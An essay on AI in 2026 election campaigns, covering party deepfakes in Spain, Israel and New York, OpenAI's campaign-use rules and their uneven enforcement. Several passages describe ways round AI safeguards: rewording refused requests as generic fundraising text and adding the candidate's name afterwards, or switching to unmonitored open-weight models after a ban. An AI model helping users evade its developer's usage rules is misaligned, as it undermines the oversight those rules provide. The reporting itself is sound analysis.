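Since 2024, a New York law has required disclosure of campaign deepfakes and let a candidate targeted by one ask a court to stop its distribution. That protection is more useful to candidates who can pay a lawyer at short notice, so it helps an unknown outsider less than an incumbent.

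Established politicians don't always face such consequences for altered images. In June 2026 the campaign of John Ferretti, who runs the town of Hempstead on Long Island, took down an altered photograph that appeared to show his Democratic rival beside New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani (Phillips, 2026, *Hempstead Supervisor John Ferretti's campaign takes down altered photo*). Rinaldi allegedly also used fakes to try to link an opponent to Mamdani. The cases differ too much to prove a double standard, since prosecutors accuse Rinaldi of a series of forgeries.

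### What AI companies allow

AI companies also restrict campaigns. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy banned "political campaigning or lobbying", including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. The Mozilla Foundation tested the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

The rules still forbid candidates to use OpenAI's tools to make advertisements, according to the Post's report. But 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, and two stated in their filings that they had used it for advertising. About 30 parties and political committees also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. An ordinary subscription is $20 a month, so that would cover about 40 people for a year, and money clearly isn't what keeps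 small groups from using ChatGPT.

Enforcement was inconsistent. In the summer of 2026 the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When reporters repeated the request a few weeks later, it refused. ChatGPT also wrote a donation email for a named candidate, then rejected the same request later that day. Wilson complained that a campaign may use ChatGPT to work out its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting that policy.

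In October OpenAI set up an election "war room" to catch misuse of its products (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*). Stricter enforcement would probably affect open campaigns first, because they name their candidate in their requests and list their subscriptions in public filings. Informal groups that field no candidates don't make such filings.

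Company rules are harder for extremists to work around. If ChatGPT refuses a moderate campaign's request, the campaign can ask for general fundraising language, which ChatGPT offered the Post's reporters as an alternative, and add the candidate's name afterwards. A neo-Nazi group wants the content that companies try hardest to block, and no company gains by making an exception for it. If a company closes the group's account, the group also has no professional consultants to do the work instead.

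Content rules therefore probably restrict small radical groups more than anyone else. But nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots refuse such groups, and reporters' tests of the AfD's Alternita software showed that the rules don't always work.

A group can avoid company rules altogether by using an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Once a group has a copy, no company can switch it off or see what the group asks it to write. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi, which had built a super PAC a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

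Open-weight models limit how much any ban can achieve, but they don't make access equal. Somebody has to install the model, find a computer that can run it, and accept results that are usually somewhat worse than those of the best commercial products. One capable volunteer can do this for a group of forty, but many such groups don't have one. A large party has little need for open-weight models because commercial products already do most of what it wants.

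### When large parties stop holding back

The outsiders' advantage in all this depends on established parties continuing to restrain themselves, and in 2026 some very large ones didn't.

In October 2026 Spain's conservative People's Party (PP), then the main opposition, published a video on its official accounts in which AI versions of people linked to the governing Socialists appeared to admit to wrongdoing, such as taking kickbacks. The German signatories had promised not to do this. Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on the video. A fake Begoña Gómez, the prime minister's wife, talked about getting a university post thanks to her husband's job. The real Gómez denies wrongdoing. The video carried an AI notice in tiny, nearly transparent letters and had almost 2 million views within days.

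The PP said everyone could see the characters weren't real. Most of the nine legal experts consulted by the newspaper *El País* thought the video was legal because it carried a label and was plainly political satire. Spain's electoral board dismissed the Socialists' complaint on 19 November, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026). But a Madrid court summoned the party to a conciliation hearing over a complaint by Leire Díez, a former Socialist whose face and voice the video imitated, as Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) reports.

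A judge also rejected Gómez's own complaint, ruling that the video was not harassment (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*). News of the decision came on 3 December, four days after the general election, when the PP's leader was already negotiating a government with the far-right party Vox. Nobody knows whether the video won or lost the PP any votes, but it evidently didn't keep the party out of power.

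These decisions should protect small parties that make similar satire, but paying for a legal defence could use up a small party's budget for the year, even if it wins.

In Israel's 2026 campaign, the governing party, Likud, used AI in a larger share of its posts than any other party. Kennedy (2026), in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, reports that researchers at Israel's Open University analysed more than 50,000 posts by politicians and parties and found AI-generated material in almost 15 per cent. Likud's share was just under a third, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, its leader, used AI in more than a quarter of his own messages. One post showed his rival Gadi Eisenkot holding a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, who leads an Arab party, to suggest that Arab politicians would control an Eisenkot government.

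Likud's share is more than four times the AfD's 7 per cent in 2025, although the two studies may have counted differently and the tools improved in between. Any scruples German parties had were not common to established parties in general. Likud used AI heavily even though Israel's election committee required labels on all AI posts.

A researcher who analysed Israeli posts for Kennedy found that AI content got nearly three times as many likes as other posts. The gap was much smaller in Germany, where AI content got 34 per cent more engagement, but Netanyahu's huge following may explain part of the Israeli result.

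In the United States, where Republican groups made most of the AI advertisements in 2026, Harbath described growing tension among Democrats, whose question she summed up as "If the right is using it, why aren't we?" She compared AI with negative advertising, which politicians keep using because it works, although voters say they dislike it. Such pressure makes a voluntary pact fragile, particularly when it leaves out the rival its members fear most, as the German pact did.

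When parties use AI to deceive voters, the public may turn against AI before it turns against any party. In the second experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, 38 per cent of the people who had read about deceptive campaigning wanted an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 per cent of those who had read nothing. The party that deceives keeps whatever votes it wins, but any stricter rules that followed would restrict everyone who uses AI, including small honest groups.

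If large parties start publishing fakes too, fringe groups will lose most of the advantage they had as the only ones willing to do so. They will still be able to post material too hateful for a party that hopes to govern. They may also face less backlash, because a crude AI attack from a tiny extremist party looks less scandalous once a prime minister has published something similar.
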